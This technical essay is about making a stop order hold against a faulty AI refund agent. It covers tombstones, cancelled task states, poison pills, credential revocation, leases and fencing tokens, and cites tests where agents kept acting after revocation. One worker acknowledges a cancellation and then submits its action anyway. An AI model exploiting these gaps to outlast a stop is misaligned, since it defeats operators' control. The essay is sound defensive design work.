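RAMCloud, a storage system that serves data from memory and keeps a log on disk for recovery, sets no time limit on tombstones. When a server fails, RAMCloud restores its data from the log, which may still contain objects that users have deleted. A tombstone must therefore remain until the deleted object is gone from the log. Each tombstone records which segment of the log held the object, so the system can check whether that segment still exists. A safer rule would be hard to find, but this one has high overhead.

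A tombstone takes up about 42 bytes, close to the size of the smallest object, and RAMCloud can't discard the tombstone until it has cleaned the old object off the disk.

Cassandra makes a similar check within a single machine. Instaclustr's *Managing Tombstones in Apache Cassandra* lists three conditions for dropping a tombstone. The tombstone must be older than the grace period, its table must be undergoing compaction (the merging of data files), and the compaction must include every file that could contain the old data. Between machines, Cassandra relies on the ten-day grace period because no machine can inspect an offline machine's disk. Proving that no replica still holds the old data would require coordination among all replicas.

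### Cancelled tasks as tombstones

In systems that run tasks for AI agents, a "cancelled" status that can never change acts as a readable tombstone. A late progress report can't return the task to "working", just as an old copy of a job can't replace a newer tombstone. The protection lasts only as long as the record and covers only the identifier in it.

The Model Context Protocol is a standard through which AI applications call outside tools. If a call will take a long time, the server can return a task, which is a durable record with an identifier and a status. Model Context Protocol (2026) announced in July that tasks had moved from the experimental core of the standard to an extension. The Model Context Protocol overview of the extension lists completed, failed and cancelled as terminal, meaning that a task's state doesn't change after reaching one of them. Model Context Protocol's *Enum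 McpTaskStatus* gives the same rule for the official C# library.

But the record of a cancellation can be short-lived. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, the server may set a time limit after which it can delete the task, and the limit runs from the task's creation, not its cancellation. With a limit of one hour, a refund task created at 11:05 and cancelled at noon can disappear at 12:05. The client may delete its own data about the task as soon as it sends the cancellation, so five minutes later there may be no record of it on either side. If the client then asks for the task, the server may return a "not found" error with the same code that it uses for an identifier that never existed.

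The server generates the identifiers, so a client can't start new work under an old one. But if the agent repeats the tool call, the server can create a new task with a new identifier, and the cancelled record doesn't apply to it.

Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for delegating work between agents, has the same gap. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* lists four terminal states: completed, failed, canceled and rejected. According to A2A's *Life of a Task*, a task in a terminal state can't restart, and any follow-up needs a new task. *Life of a Task* gives bookkeeping reasons for this rule, such as letting clients rely on a finished task staying unchanged. Under the A2A specification, a new task can share a context with the cancelled one and inherit its conversation. A client could ask the refund agent to carry on, and the agent would continue the old conversation under a new task whose status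 doesn't show the cancellation. A2A servers may also purge old tasks, and they return the same error for invalid, expired and purged identifiers.

In Temporal, a durable execution engine, the application chooses each workflow's identifier, often a business reference such as an order number. The shop could run job 4417 as `refund-4417`. A tombstone on that name would block every later attempt at the refund that used the same name. According to Temporal's *Workflow Id and Run Id*, a reuse policy determines whether a cancelled workflow's name can be used again.

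| Reuse policy | A new start of `refund-4417` after the operator's cancellation has taken effect |
|---|---|
| Allow Duplicate (the default) | Temporal accepts it |
| Allow Duplicate Failed Only | Temporal accepts it, because only a completed run blocks the name |
| Reject Duplicate | Temporal refuses it while it retains the old run, then accepts it |

In Temporal, only the Reject Duplicate policy treats a cancellation as a tombstone. The tombstone expires because Temporal can check only workflows that closed within the retention period, which is 30 days by default. If a forgotten script starts `refund-4417` 31 days after it was cancelled, the refund runs.

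Users have run into this limit. In *Being able to start workflow even though AllowDuplicateFailedOnly is used*, a user with a three-day retention period reports that the system refused to repeat a completed workflow for three days and then accepted it. The user was told that this is by design. In *Retention and duplicate workflow policy*, another user, aksdb, asked whether trying to reuse a name would restart the retention period. The answer was that the name becomes available once the period ends, with a link to an open proposal to separate the two time limits. Demers and colleagues' certificates work as aksdb hoped, because encountering an old copy renews the activation timestamp.

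According to Dapr's *[1.18] Breaking change on workflow id reuse policy*, creating a new workflow can no longer overwrite the history of an earlier one with the same identifier. A purge command or a retention policy can still remove the history, which presumably frees the identifier for reuse.

### Which stop records may expire

A job's tombstone may expire once no copy of the job can return. For job 4417, the tombstone has to outlast the longest permitted outage plus the repair interval, the oldest backup the shop might restore, and any queue or script that could still submit the job. If the shop can't put a limit on one of these, it should keep the tombstone.

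A cancelled status in MCP, A2A or Temporal may expire on a schedule the operator doesn't control, so it shouldn't be the only record of a stop. The shop should also record the cancellation in its own data store, under the refund's job number. A repeated tool call gets a new task identifier, but it still concerns job 4417, so a worker that checks the job number will find the cancellation.

When someone clears a stop on the whole agent, the shop has to keep the "released" entry for a while, because it cancels old copies of the stop just as a tombstone cancels old copies of a job. If the shop purges the entry too early, a returning replica can bring back the stop and take a healthy agent down. That is inconvenient, but no money leaves the shop. The entry that authorises the current epoch has to stay until that epoch ends, because a supervisor that finds no record should keep the agent down.

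A stop record must not expire until someone clears it. It guards against new attempts to start the agent as well as old copies of its work, and a supervisor or deployment tool can try to start the agent for as long as the program is installed anywhere. Open stops don't need to be purged to save storage, because an organization will rarely have more than a handful of them, even though it may delete thousands of jobs a day.

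## Poison-pill messages in queues and actor systems

The operator could also stop the refund agent by putting a poison pill, a message telling it to terminate, in the agent's queue. Unlike SIGKILL, the pill lets a program finish its current job and close its connections. But reading the pill removes it from the queue, so a copy of the agent that starts a minute later finds no record of the order to stop.

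### A pill in a mailbox

An *actor* is a unit of a program that has private data and that other parts can reach only by sending it messages. The messages wait in a queue called the actor's *mailbox*, and the actor handles them one at a time. Akka and its open-source fork, Apache Pekko, are toolkits for building programs out of actors, and both have a built-in `PoisonPill` message.

According to Apache Pekko's *Classic Actors*, a poison pill joins the mailbox like any other message, and the actor stops when it reaches the pill. Suppose a single actor pays a shop's refunds. It is working on job 4417, and job 4418 is waiting, when an operator orders the actor to stop. Job 4419 then arrives. What happens to each job depends on how the operator gives the order.

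| Order | Job 4417 (in progress) | Job 4418 (already waiting) | Job 4419 (arrives later) |
|---|---|---|---|
| `PoisonPill` | Paid | Paid | Undelivered |
| Pekko's `stop` call | Paid | Undelivered | Undelivered |
| SIGKILL to the whole process | Cut off, perhaps after the payment went through | Lost from memory | Undelivered |

By default, Pekko sends undelivered messages to an address called dead letters.

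Pekko also has a `Kill` message, which makes the actor fail with an exception. The actor's supervisor then resumes, restarts or stops it, depending on the supervision strategy. The default strategy stops it, but under one that restarts failed actors, the replacement keeps the mailbox and pays job 4419.

None of these messages can interrupt an actor halfway through a job, as Petabridge's *how to stop an actor* explains for Akka.NET, a version of Akka for .NET. If the actor is waiting for a language model to approve job 4417, it will finish waiting and pay the refund before it stops. Petabridge also notes that `PoisonPill` gives the sender no confirmation. A separate function, `GracefulStop`, reports whether the actor stopped within a time limit.

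Even that confirmation covers only one *incarnation* of the actor, because a program can create another under the same name once the first has stopped. Apache Pekko's *Class PoisonPill$* describes the pill as a message that will "terminate the Actor permanently", but this is true only of the incarnation that receives it.

The pill can also take effect too early. In *Safely shutting down a persistent actor*, Veiga Ortiz warns that it can cause unexpected behavior in actors that save their state. While such an actor is saving, it sets incoming commands aside, and it may process the pill before those commands.

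### Three workers and one queue

The refund agent runs as three workers that share a queue. Taking an item from a shared queue normally removes it, as MIT's course notes describe for `take()` in Java's `BlockingQueue`, so each pill stops only one worker and the operator needs three. DZone's *producers and consumers part 3* warns that the technique could fail completely when a queue has several producers and consumers. Bhardwaj recommends it for a known, fixed set of workers, but automatic recovery violates that condition.

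Suppose the operator adds three pills at noon. The workers on hosts B and C are each processing a long complaint, and host A's supervisor restarts its worker after any exit.

| Time | Worker on host A | Pills left |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Takes a pill and exits | 2 |
| 12:00:01 | Restarts, takes a pill and exits | 1 |
| 12:00:02 | Restarts, takes the last pill and exits | 0 |
| 12:00:03 | Restarts and waits for jobs | 0 |

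When B and C finish their complaints, they find no pill and carry on. All three workers are running, although each pill worked as intended.

One fix is for each worker to put the pill back before it exits. A single pill can then stop any number of workers, including restarted ones. This is about as close as a plain queue gets to a stop record. But the pill goes to the back of the queue, so a restarted worker first pays any refunds ahead of it. A worker may also lose the pill if it crashes before putting it back.

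The pill's place in the queue matters even without restarts. If 42 refunds are ahead of it and each takes 15 seconds, three workers will spend three and a half minutes paying them all before they reach the pill. A queue that sorts messages by priority could deliver the pill first, so that each worker stops after its current job. But that makes a restart by a supervisor worse, because the 42 refunds are still in the queue and the new worker will pay them unless something else stops it.

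### When the queue delivers the pill again

A durable queue such as Amazon's redelivers a message unless the worker deletes it to acknowledge it. A worker that receives a poison pill can delete it or leave it in the queue, but neither makes the shutdown durable.

If the worker deletes the pill and then exits, its replacement finds no pill. If it exits without deleting the pill, the pill reappears after the 30-second visibility timeout and stops whichever worker takes it next. If the supervisor restarts workers in a tenth of a second, the agent could be paying refunds for most of each 30-second period. The pill may also still be in the queue at 14:00, when the operator has fixed the agent and authorised a restart, and it will then stop healthy workers.

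An unacknowledged pill behaves like a *poison message*, a job that accidentally crashes its consumer. For example, a complaint might contain a character that the agent's code can't handle. The worker crashes before it can delete the job, so the queue gives the job to another worker, which also crashes. Many queues can be set to move a message aside after a certain number of failed deliveries. This is sensible for a malformed complaint, but it would also remove the operator's pill, ending the stop after an arbitrary number of attempts.

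An actor's mailbox is usually only in memory, so a crash erases it. If the process on host A crashes at 12:01 while the pill is waiting behind several refunds, the refunds come back because the shop's durable queue still has them. The pill was only in the mailbox, so the new actor never receives it.

### Entities that Pekko remembers

Pekko's cluster sharding spreads actors, which it calls entities, over several machines. A sender addresses an entity by an identifier, such as a customer number, and Pekko starts the entity if it isn't already running. Any message sent to a stopped entity can therefore restart it.

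In *Permanently stopping a persisted single entity in a cluster shard*, Cheng (2017) told other Akka users that a poison pill, the `stop` call and `Passivate` (sharding's own shutdown request) had all failed to keep an entity down, because messages were still arriving for its identifier. Justin du coeur replied that sharding is supposed to work this way and has no concept of a permanently dead entity.

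`Passivate` is mainly a way to save memory. An entity sends it to the entity's manager in Pekko, which replies with a stop message the programmer chooses. `PoisonPill` is suitable, according to Apache Pekko's *Passivate*. Pekko holds any messages that arrive before the entity has stopped and then delivers them to a new incarnation, so a complaint that arrives in those few milliseconds starts the entity again almost at once.

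Apache Pekko's *Cluster Sharding* describes an optional setting called "remember entities". With it, Pekko stores a list of running entities and recreates them after a crash, or after moving them to another machine, without waiting for a message. Pekko keeps the list on disk by default, so the entities also return after the whole cluster shuts down. If an entity stops without using `Passivate`, for instance because someone sent it a poison pill directly, Pekko restarts it after ten seconds, or sooner if a message arrives.

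`Passivate`, which the documentation presents as the way to stop a remembered entity permanently, only removes the entity from the list of entities that should run. The entity still starts again when it receives a message, because the list has no way to record that an entity must not run.

Removing an entity from the list can also fail. In *Akka-Cluster*, a user reports that after a temporary database fault, Akka failed to save the event recording that an entity had stopped. Two machines were affected, and one logged errors for 14 hours. In *ClusterSharding.Passivate going to Dead Letters*, another user with "remember entities" switched on found `Passivate` requests among the undelivered messages.

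Du coeur suggested that the entity save an "I Am Dead" event in its own history. If a message starts the entity again, it reads the event and stops. Du coeur conceded that this is somewhat inefficient, since every message to a dead entity starts it again. With "remember entities" on, the entity also has to stop itself through `Passivate`. If it just exits, Pekko will restart it every ten seconds for as long as the cluster runs.

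For the refund agent, an event in the entity's own history is weaker than a stop record that only operators can change, because the faulty code both writes the event and controls whether it takes effect. Requests to stop have a similar weakness. In *How to stop cluster sharding entities?*, pawelkaczor asked whether an outside actor could send `Passivate`, and suspected that it couldn't because only the entity has the necessary address. If so, an operator would have to rely on the entity to request its own shutdown. It is safer to check the stop record before any message reaches the entity, and again when the entity starts.

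### SBD's pill on disk

SBD, a tool for Linux clusters, stores its poison pills on disk. When a machine (a *node*) fails, the cluster moves its services to another node. But the failed node may only be unreachable and still writing to shared data, so the cluster has to shut it down or restart it before moving the services, which is known as fencing the node. ClusterLabs, which develops Linux cluster software, calls SBD's shared storage a "disk-based poison pill".

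In a cluster that uses SBD, each node has a slot on one to three shared disks. To fence node1, another node writes a poison pill, a message such as `reset` or `off`, in node1's slot. The SBD program on node1 reads the slot continually and carries out the command immediately. Dell's *How to implement SBD STONITH in Linux clusters* explains that the cluster can safely move node1's services only after node1 has accepted the pill.

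The sender doesn't need a reply from node1, which may be unable to send one. SBD uses a watchdog, a timer that restarts the machine unless SBD keeps resetting it. In an example in Debian's *sbd*, the watchdog timeout is 15 seconds, and the sender treats a message as delivered after 30 seconds. By then, either node1 has read the message, or it has lost contact with the disk and the watchdog has restarted it.

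As an exception, a node that loses most of its SBD disks can by default keep running if it is healthy and still in contact with a majority of the cluster. Debian's manual warns that the cluster can't fence successfully in this state.

After node1 restarts, the message is still in its slot, and SBD's start mode determines whether it prevents SBD from starting. In the default mode, `always`, SBD starts regardless of the slot's contents and clears the slot, so the pill's only effect is to restart the node. In the other mode, `clean`, SBD starts only if the slot is empty or contains the `exit` message left by an orderly shutdown, so a `reset`, `off` or `crashdump` message prevents SBD from starting.

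SBD starts before the rest of the cluster software, so when it refuses to start, node1's clustered services stay down too. The operating system still boots, and a program that systemd runs outside the cluster will start as usual.

The default suits SBD's main purpose of restarting a faulty node and returning it to service. SUSE's *Changing the Configuration of SBD* (2026) describes a node that reboots and rejoins before the others consider the fencing complete, which can split the cluster into parts that act independently. A start delay prevents this, but the node still rejoins without a human decision. An operator who wants the node to stay down until someone has examined it needs `clean`.

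SBD also fails closed if it can't read its disks at boot. According to the manual, if SBD uses one disk and can't read it, neither SBD nor the cluster services will start. With three disks, SBD needs at least two.

To let a fenced node start again, an administrator clears its slot with this command:

`sbd -d /dev/sda1 message node1 clear`

The manual advises against sending `clear` by hand because it could overwrite a fencing message from the cluster. Each slot holds only one message, so even a harmless `test` message can erase a pending `reset`, and a slot can't store separate stop orders from an operator and a security engineer. Before writing to a slot, the administrator should read it and make sure that nothing is trying to fence the node. If the watchdog restarts a node before anyone has written to its slot, the slot is empty and `clean` mode lets the node start.

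### Writing the record before sending the pill

A poison pill affects only the process that receives it. A shutdown must also apply to processes that start later, so it needs a lasting record. The operator of the refund agent should write and sync the stop record before sending the pills. Each worker reads the record when it starts and again before each job.

The pill is still useful because it wakes a worker that is waiting at an empty queue and triggers a tidy shutdown. If the pill is lost, an idle worker stays up longer than it should, but it finds the record before it can begin another refund. Workers can also delete the pill before they exit, since their replacements will read the record. Like a re-sent stop, each pill should carry the original epoch number, so a worker in epoch 8 can delete a leftover pill from epoch 7 and keep working.

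## Revoked credentials and expiring leases

A stop record only stops programs whose code checks it. The helper program on host A doesn't check it, and neither does the proxy that keeps retrying a payment, but both need a token that the payment service accepts. If the operator revokes that token, no refunds will go out even if the supervisor on host A keeps restarting the agent.

A *credential*, such as a token, is data that a program presents to prove that it may act. The *issuer* is the service that hands out credentials. Taking away a program's authority helps with the effect guarantee, but the restart guarantee still requires the stop record.

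### Refusing, revoking and letting lapse

The operator can revoke existing credentials, rely on short-lived ones to expire, or have the issuer refuse new ones.

The issuer has to start refusing the agent new tokens before the operator revokes the existing ones. A restarted program usually signs in again automatically with a key stored on its host, so if the operator revokes the 11:40 token while the issuer is still granting requests, the new copy will have another within a second. The refusal should cover the agent's identity rather than one process or token, since every copy will request a token. The issuer can also crash and recover, so it should check the stop record for the refusal on each request rather than rely only on memory.

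Some commercial kill switches for agents work this way. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) lists Microsoft Entra Agent ID among the current tools for identifying and managing agents. With Entra Agent ID, an administrator can disable an agent's identity so that the agent can't obtain new tokens. Buyers of any such product should ask what happens to the tokens the agent already holds.

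### How long authority outlasts the stop

Suppose the issuer stops issuing and renewing credentials at time *t*, each credential lasts for a period *L*, and no two clocks differ by more than *s*. In the worst case, a copy of the agent obtained a credential just before *t*. By the issuer's clock, that credential expires at *t* + *L*. The payment service compares the expiry time with its own clock, which may be up to *s* behind, so it may go on accepting the credential for a further *s*. The last acceptance therefore comes no later than

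*t* + *L* + *s*.

In the refund example, the operator's noon order takes five seconds to reach the issuer, so *t* is 12:00:05. If clocks differ by up to 30 seconds, a 60-minute token can allow refunds until 13:00:35, and a 60-second token until 12:01:35. The 11:40 token would expire before 13:00:35, but the operator can't count on that unless the issuer's log shows no copy has fetched a newer one.

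If each of the three copies pays a refund every 15 seconds, together they pay 12 a minute. They could then pay up to 726 refunds after the stop with 60-minute tokens, compared with up to 18 with 60-second tokens. At €80 per refund, the difference is more than €56,000.

Revocation can end the authority sooner, depending on how the payment service checks tokens. In each row of this table, the issuer also refuses new tokens from 12:00:05.

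| Existing tokens | How the payment service checks them | Last acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Last 60 minutes, not revoked | Signature and expiry time | 13:00:35 |
| Last 60 seconds, not revoked | Signature and expiry time | 12:01:35 |
| Last 60 minutes, revoked at 12:00:05 | Asks the issuer about every request | 12:00:05 |
| Last 60 minutes, revoked at 12:00:05 | Asks the issuer and reuses each answer for five minutes | 12:05:05 |
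| Last 60 minutes, revoked at 12:00:05 | Signature and expiry time | 13:00:35 |

In the last row, revocation has no effect at all, because the payment service never contacts the issuer.

### Choosing the length of a lease

A short-lived, renewable credential is a lease. In *Leases*, Gray and Cheriton (1989) introduced the idea for file servers. A workstation that read a file received a lease of perhaps ten seconds, during which nobody could change the file without that workstation's approval. If the workstation crashed or lost its connection, the server waited for the lease to run out and then allowed the change.

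An operator can handle an unreachable host in the same way. Even if host A is cut off from everything except the payment service, its lease expires without any message reaching it. The issuer also doesn't need a complete list of the leases it has granted. Gray and Cheriton point out that a server can remember only the longest term it ever granted and wait that long after a crash.

In that design, the holder checks whether its own lease has expired. Relying on this check to stop an agent is risky, because a faulty agent might skip it or its host's clock might run slow. The payment service should check the lease instead.

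Short leases need frequent renewal, but the renewals can add little traffic. Gray and Cheriton calculated that, for an unshared file, a ten-second lease cut the traffic for keeping copies consistent to a tenth of its level without a lease, and total server traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired. Those figures describe file access on a 1980s research system. Three copies of the refund agent that renew halfway through each term would make 144 renewals a day with 60-minute tokens and 8,640 with 60-second tokens, which is still a light load for a server.

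The more serious drawback of short-lived tokens is that healthy agents stop when the issuer fails. If agents renew at the halfway point, 60-minute tokens let them keep working through an issuer failure of up to 30 minutes, but 60-second tokens allow only 30 seconds. After a full minute without the issuer, every copy using 60-second tokens has lost its authority, just as if an operator had stopped it. Refunds can wait, but a service that routes emergency calls would be safer with longer-lived credentials and a resource that checks every request for revocation.

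A medium token lifetime may be too short to outlast an issuer failure and still too long to stop work in time. Five-minute tokens survive an issuer failure of two and a half minutes, but the last acceptance is at 12:05:35, too late to prevent the refund at 12:05. Running several issuers makes a total failure less likely, but the stop has to reach each of them, which can make *t* later.

Differences between clocks limit how short a useful lease can be. Gray and Cheriton calculate how long a holder can rely on a lease by subtracting the delivery time and an allowance for clock differences from the term the server grants. With a 30-second allowance, a holder can rely on a 60-second lease for less than 30 seconds, which removes the margin for an issuer failure, and can't rely on a 30-second lease at all. The shop should therefore synchronise its clocks more closely before it shortens its leases.

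The bound is also only as reliable as the figure for *s*. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) treats expiry as evidence that authority has ended only if the time source is authenticated and clock differences and delays have a stated limit. Otherwise, its protocol reports the result as indeterminate, however much time has passed.

### What the OAuth standard promises

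OAuth is a standard for giving a program limited access to another service. The program presents an *access token* to the service and may also hold a *refresh token*, which it can use to get new access tokens from the issuer. *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) defines how a program asks the issuer to cancel either token.

The standard requires issuers to support revoking refresh tokens, but only recommends it for access tokens. If an issuer doesn't support revoking access tokens, revoking the refresh token prevents renewal, but the current access token continues to work until it expires.

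Revoking only the access token can also fail to stop the refund agent. The issuer may also cancel the matching refresh token, but if it doesn't, the agent exchanges that token for a new access token and carries on. The operator should revoke the refresh token, which should also cancel every access token based on the same grant if the issuer supports that.

A successful reply to a revocation request doesn't prove that the token has stopped working. The issuer returns the same success code, 200, whether it revoked the token or the submitted token was invalid. An operator who pastes in a token with its last character missing gets a 200, and the real token still works. The standard also allows for a delay before the revocation takes effect on every server. During that delay, the client is required not to use the token, but an operator can't rely on a faulty agent to follow that rule.

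The standard by Lodderstedt and colleagues mainly serves users who log out or uninstall an application. The issuer accepts a revocation request only from the client that received the token, so an operator revoking an agent's token would need the agent's own sign-in details or a separate administrative command. The standard allows issuers to cancel tokens by other means but does not define such a command. A revocation is also only an entry in the issuer's database, so restoring a backup made before the revocation can make the token valid again.

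### What revocation misses

Zhu and Wang list what can remain after an issuer revokes a token: credentials derived from it, cached authorisations, work that another system has already accepted, and effects that never depended on the token. A token that services check only by signature can also keep working, because they can verify it without contacting the issuer. Lodderstedt and colleagues note that immediate revocation of such a token requires an extra exchange between the issuer and the service, which their standard does not define.

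*Cached decisions* cause problems when a revocation stops just short of the services that need it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026) tested this in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* with eight gateways, programs that check each tool call before passing it on. Keycloak, an open-source identity server, sent revocations to two receivers, each of which had to inform four gateways. The experimenters then blocked the network between one receiver and its gateways.

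That receiver acknowledged the revocation and saved it to disk, so Keycloak recorded a successful delivery. But the revocation did not reach the receiver's four gateways, which allowed all 112 of the 225 calls assigned to them. Every allowed call created a file or a database row. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and again on a second set of machines. When the network worked, no call got through. The experimenters chose how to divide the calls, so 112 in 225 is not an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice.

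Liu and colleagues also ran a live AI agent on ten file and database tasks and revoked its authority after its first tool call. When the revocation reached the gateways, they refused all 31 of the agent's further calls. When the revocation stopped at the receivers, all 344 of the agent's further calls went through, and 145 of them changed something.

Checking the receivers could not have revealed the difference, since they hold the same records whether or not the gateways have acted. Reports from the gateways help but can arrive after a call has already gone through. Only one of eight test cases was a completed revocation. A rule that trusted the receivers' records wrongly declared completion in the other seven, and a rule that trusted the gateways' reports was wrong in five. Liu and colleagues therefore require a report from every gateway and a separate check, over a set period, that no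 forbidden effect occurred. For the refund agent, the payment service's confirmation of the block is not enough, and someone should also check the bank's ledger for refunds made after the stop.

Once Keycloak has an acknowledgement for a revocation, it no longer treats that revocation as pending, so a gateway that later requests missed messages won't receive it. Something has to detect when a gateway's report is missing and resend the revocation.

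A *derived credential* is one that a program obtains by presenting another credential. Suppose the refund agent uses its 60-second token to obtain a 24-hour token for a batch-payment service. If it does this just before the short token expires, the batch service will accept refunds until 12:01:35 the next day, because the lifetimes add up along the chain. Issuers can prevent this by setting each derived credential to expire no later than the one presented to obtain it. Otherwise, the operator needs a record of every exchange so that she can revoke each token.

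A job that a service has already accepted may not need a credential when it runs. A payment service might check the token at 11:59, schedule a refund for 14:00, and pay it without another check. Revoking the token at noon does not stop that refund. The operator has to cancel it separately, or the payment service has to check the token again before it pays.

Zhu and Wang tested a similar gap with a worker process that had already scheduled an action when the order to cancel arrived. The worker acknowledged the cancellation and then submitted the action anyway. The test resource accepted the action in both runs that relied on cancellation alone, and also when the issuer had retired the old authority and refused to extend it. The resource rejected the action only after installing its own block on the old epoch. This was a small local test with harmless records, but it shows that retiring an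 authority and blocking it at the resource are separate steps. A block of this kind, which the resource enforces by comparing epoch numbers, closes the gap whatever the worker does.

### Withdrawing one grant among several

Stopping one agent can cut off work that someone else has authorised. Suppose the refund agent delegates payments to a payout agent, and the shop's returns desk also uses that payout agent. If the operator withdraws the refund agent's grant and the system disables every agent below it, the returns desk can't pay anyone.

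Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, treat grants as arrows in a graph. The arrows start from roots, which are the parties that everyone trusts to give out authority, and an agent may act as long as one unbroken path leads to it from a root. If *G* is the set of all grants and reach(*G*) is the set of agents that such a path reaches, withdrawing grant *e* should cut off exactly

reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*).

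These are the agents whose paths all used the withdrawn grant. The payout agent isn't one of them, because it still has a path through the returns desk.

The VERA team replayed workflows from LangGraph and withdrew grants one at a time. In 320 cases, an agent still had another valid path to its authority. VERA preserved the agent's authority in all 320, while a rule that disables everything below the withdrawn grant cut the agent off every time. VERA's perfect score follows from its definition of the right answer, so the simpler rules' errors are more informative. Disabling everything below the grant gave the right answer in only 35.7% of 1,960 withdrawals. A rule that followed grants only within one organisation disabled too little. In all 880 cases where an agent in another organisation should have lost its authority, the rule left at least one such agent authorised.

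A stop often withdraws several grants at once, and software can get this wrong even if it handles each grant correctly. Suppose a leaked key forces the operator to withdraw the grants from both the refund agent and the returns desk. Neither withdrawal alone cuts off the payout agent, because the other path is still there. Software that checks each withdrawal separately and combines the results therefore won't disable the payout agent. In tests on random graphs, this shortcut missed at least one agent in about 21% of cases. The software should remove all the withdrawn grants before checking which agents a path still reaches.

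This rule assumes that any one path is enough, so it doesn't suit a payment that needs two approvals. Liu and colleagues also don't explain how the withdrawal reaches each service, so the problems with delays and caches described above still apply.

Keeping the payout agent running could also defeat the stop. The agent may already have taken job 4417 from the refund agent, and it could pay the €80 under its valid authority from the returns desk. Zhu and Wang require a new authorisation decision before each such job can continue under a different grant. The decision covers exactly the operation that remains, and the new grant must not depend on the withdrawn one. Job 4417 would then have to wait until the returns desk's own rules approved it.

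### Permissions that close after use

An operator has little to revoke when an agent holds few permissions at a time. *Lingering Authority* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) describes PORTICO, a monitor that sits between a coding agent and its tools and withdraws each temporary permission when the step that needed it ends.

In one task, the agent has to pass a timeout setting from one file to another. It starts with access to the first file and its tests. When it needs the second file, it asks PORTICO, which checks the request against rules written for the task and issues a *handle*, a reference that permits certain actions on that file during one epoch. Once the tests pass, PORTICO closes the handle. The agent may still remember the file's name, but any attempt to use the old handle fails before taking effect.

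The language model can't control how long a handle stays open. PORTICO acts on events, such as the result of a test it launched itself, and ignores statements from the model that a step is finished.

Santos-Grueiro isolated the effect of closing handles by comparing PORTICO with a version that issued the same handles at the same moments but never closed them. Both completed all ten runs of the task. When the agent later tried to use an old handle, PORTICO rejected all ten attempts, while the other version permitted them all. In six further cases with a live model, involving file changes, code repository changes and network requests, PORTICO blocked all six late actions and the other version carried them out. These tests confirm that closing handles blocks late actions, but they don't measure how often agents attempt them.

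For the refund agent, a handle could permit one refund and close once the payment service confirms it. If a copy restored from the 11:58 checkpoint tried to repeat the €40 refund that the agent paid at 11:59, its handle would already be closed and the monitor would refuse the request. This would work only if the monitor's own list of open handles were current, and not also restored from 11:58. PORTICO's tests covered coding tasks, so using handles for refunds extends the idea.

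Closing permissions early can keep agents from completing tasks. In 42 tests on real code repositories, agents completed 31 tasks under PORTICO and all 42 when permissions stayed open for the whole task. Some permissions closed before the agent had finished with them, and some agents didn't ask for new ones.

PORTICO controls only the tool calls that pass through it, and a call may already be on its way when a handle closes. Santos-Grueiro notes that a system handling several calls at once must either put the closure and the effect in a definite order or check the handle again immediately before the effect. For a refund, the last place where that check can happen is inside the payment service.

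## Fencing tokens and epochs

The payment service is the last place that can refuse a refund, but it needs a way to tell outdated requests from current ones. The usual method is to attach a number to every request and refuse any request whose number is too low. This method comes from distributed locking, where the aim is to hand work safely from one program to another, so using it to stop work altogether takes one more step.

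### The paused process

A lock service lets one program at a time work on a shared file or database. It normally grants the lock as a lease, so that a crashed holder doesn't block everyone else indefinitely. Kleppmann (2016), in *How to do distributed locking*, shows how a program can keep using a lock it has lost, and how numbered requests prevent the damage:

1. Client 1 acquires the lock, and the lock service gives it the number 33.
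2. Client 1 pauses just before it writes to storage.
3. The lease expires during the pause. Client 2 acquires the lock and gets the number 34.
4. Client 2 sends its write with the number 34. The storage service accepts it and saves 34 as the highest number so far.
5. Client 1 resumes where it left off and sends its write with the number 33.
6. The storage service compares 33 with 34 and refuses the write.

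These numbers are fencing tokens. Without them, the storage service would accept client 1's write, which could overwrite what client 2 had just saved. HBase, a distributed database, once had this bug.

Long pauses are more common than they may seem. In many programming languages, a program stops now and then to reclaim memory, occasionally for minutes. A slow disk, a busy processor or a stray SIGSTOP (the signal that suspends a process) can also pause it. Checking the lease immediately before the write doesn't prevent the problem, because the pause can fall between the check and the write. Network delays can cause the same problem even if the program never pauses. Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which packets arrived about 90 seconds late.

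A stop record that only the agent reads has this weakness too. The copy on host C could read the record at 11:59:59, find no stop, pause for two minutes, and then pay a refund. There is always a gap between the last check and the payment, however often the copy checks.

The tokens must also increase. Redlock, the algorithm Kleppmann was criticising, acquires a lock from a majority of several Redis servers and identifies each holder by a random value. Random values can distinguish two holders, but they can't be used to tell which one acquired the lock later. A counter on a single server is lost if the server fails, and counters on several servers can get out of sync. Kleppmann concluded that generating the tokens would probably need a consensus algorithm, which lets a group of servers agree on one sequence of values even when some fail. The shop's epoch counter needs the same protection against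 server failures and conflicting values.

### Sequencers in Chubby

Google was using numbered requests ten years earlier. *The Chubby lock service for loosely-coupled distributed systems* (Burrows, 2006) describes a lock service whose locks are advisory, so holding one doesn't prevent other programs from touching the data. To get that protection, the holder requests a *sequencer*, a string containing the lock's name, whether the lock is exclusive or shared, and a generation number that increases each time the lock goes from free to held. The holder sends the sequencer with each request, and the receiving server should refuse the request if the sequencer is no longer valid.

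A server can check a sequencer against its cached copy of Chubby's state or against the most recent sequencer it has received. The second check is simpler because the server needs no connection to Chubby. But the server can't tell that 33 is outdated until it receives a request with 34. If client 1 resumes after client 2 has acquired the lock but before client 2 has written anything, the server accepts client 1's write.

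Hazelcast's data platform includes a "fenced lock" based on Kleppmann's post and the Chubby paper, and its example narrows this gap. Each client passes its token to the outside service once it has the lock, so the service can receive the higher number before the new holder sends any work.

Chubby offers a *lock-delay* for servers that can't check sequencers. If a holder fails, Chubby withholds the lock from other clients for up to a minute, so that the old holder's delayed requests will probably arrive before the next holder begins. Burrows calls this imperfect. It would be useless for enforcing a stop, because it delays the next holder's work without blocking the old holder's requests.

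### The rule at the resource

For the refund agent, each request carries the epoch in which the issuer authorised it. The payment service stores the lowest epoch it will accept for each scope of work and applies this rule:

```
accept(scope, epoch, refund):
    begin transaction
        lock the row for scope
        if the row is missing or unreadable:  refuse
        if epoch < row.minimum:               refuse
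        if epoch > row.minimum:               row.minimum = epoch
        record the refund as accepted
    commit
```

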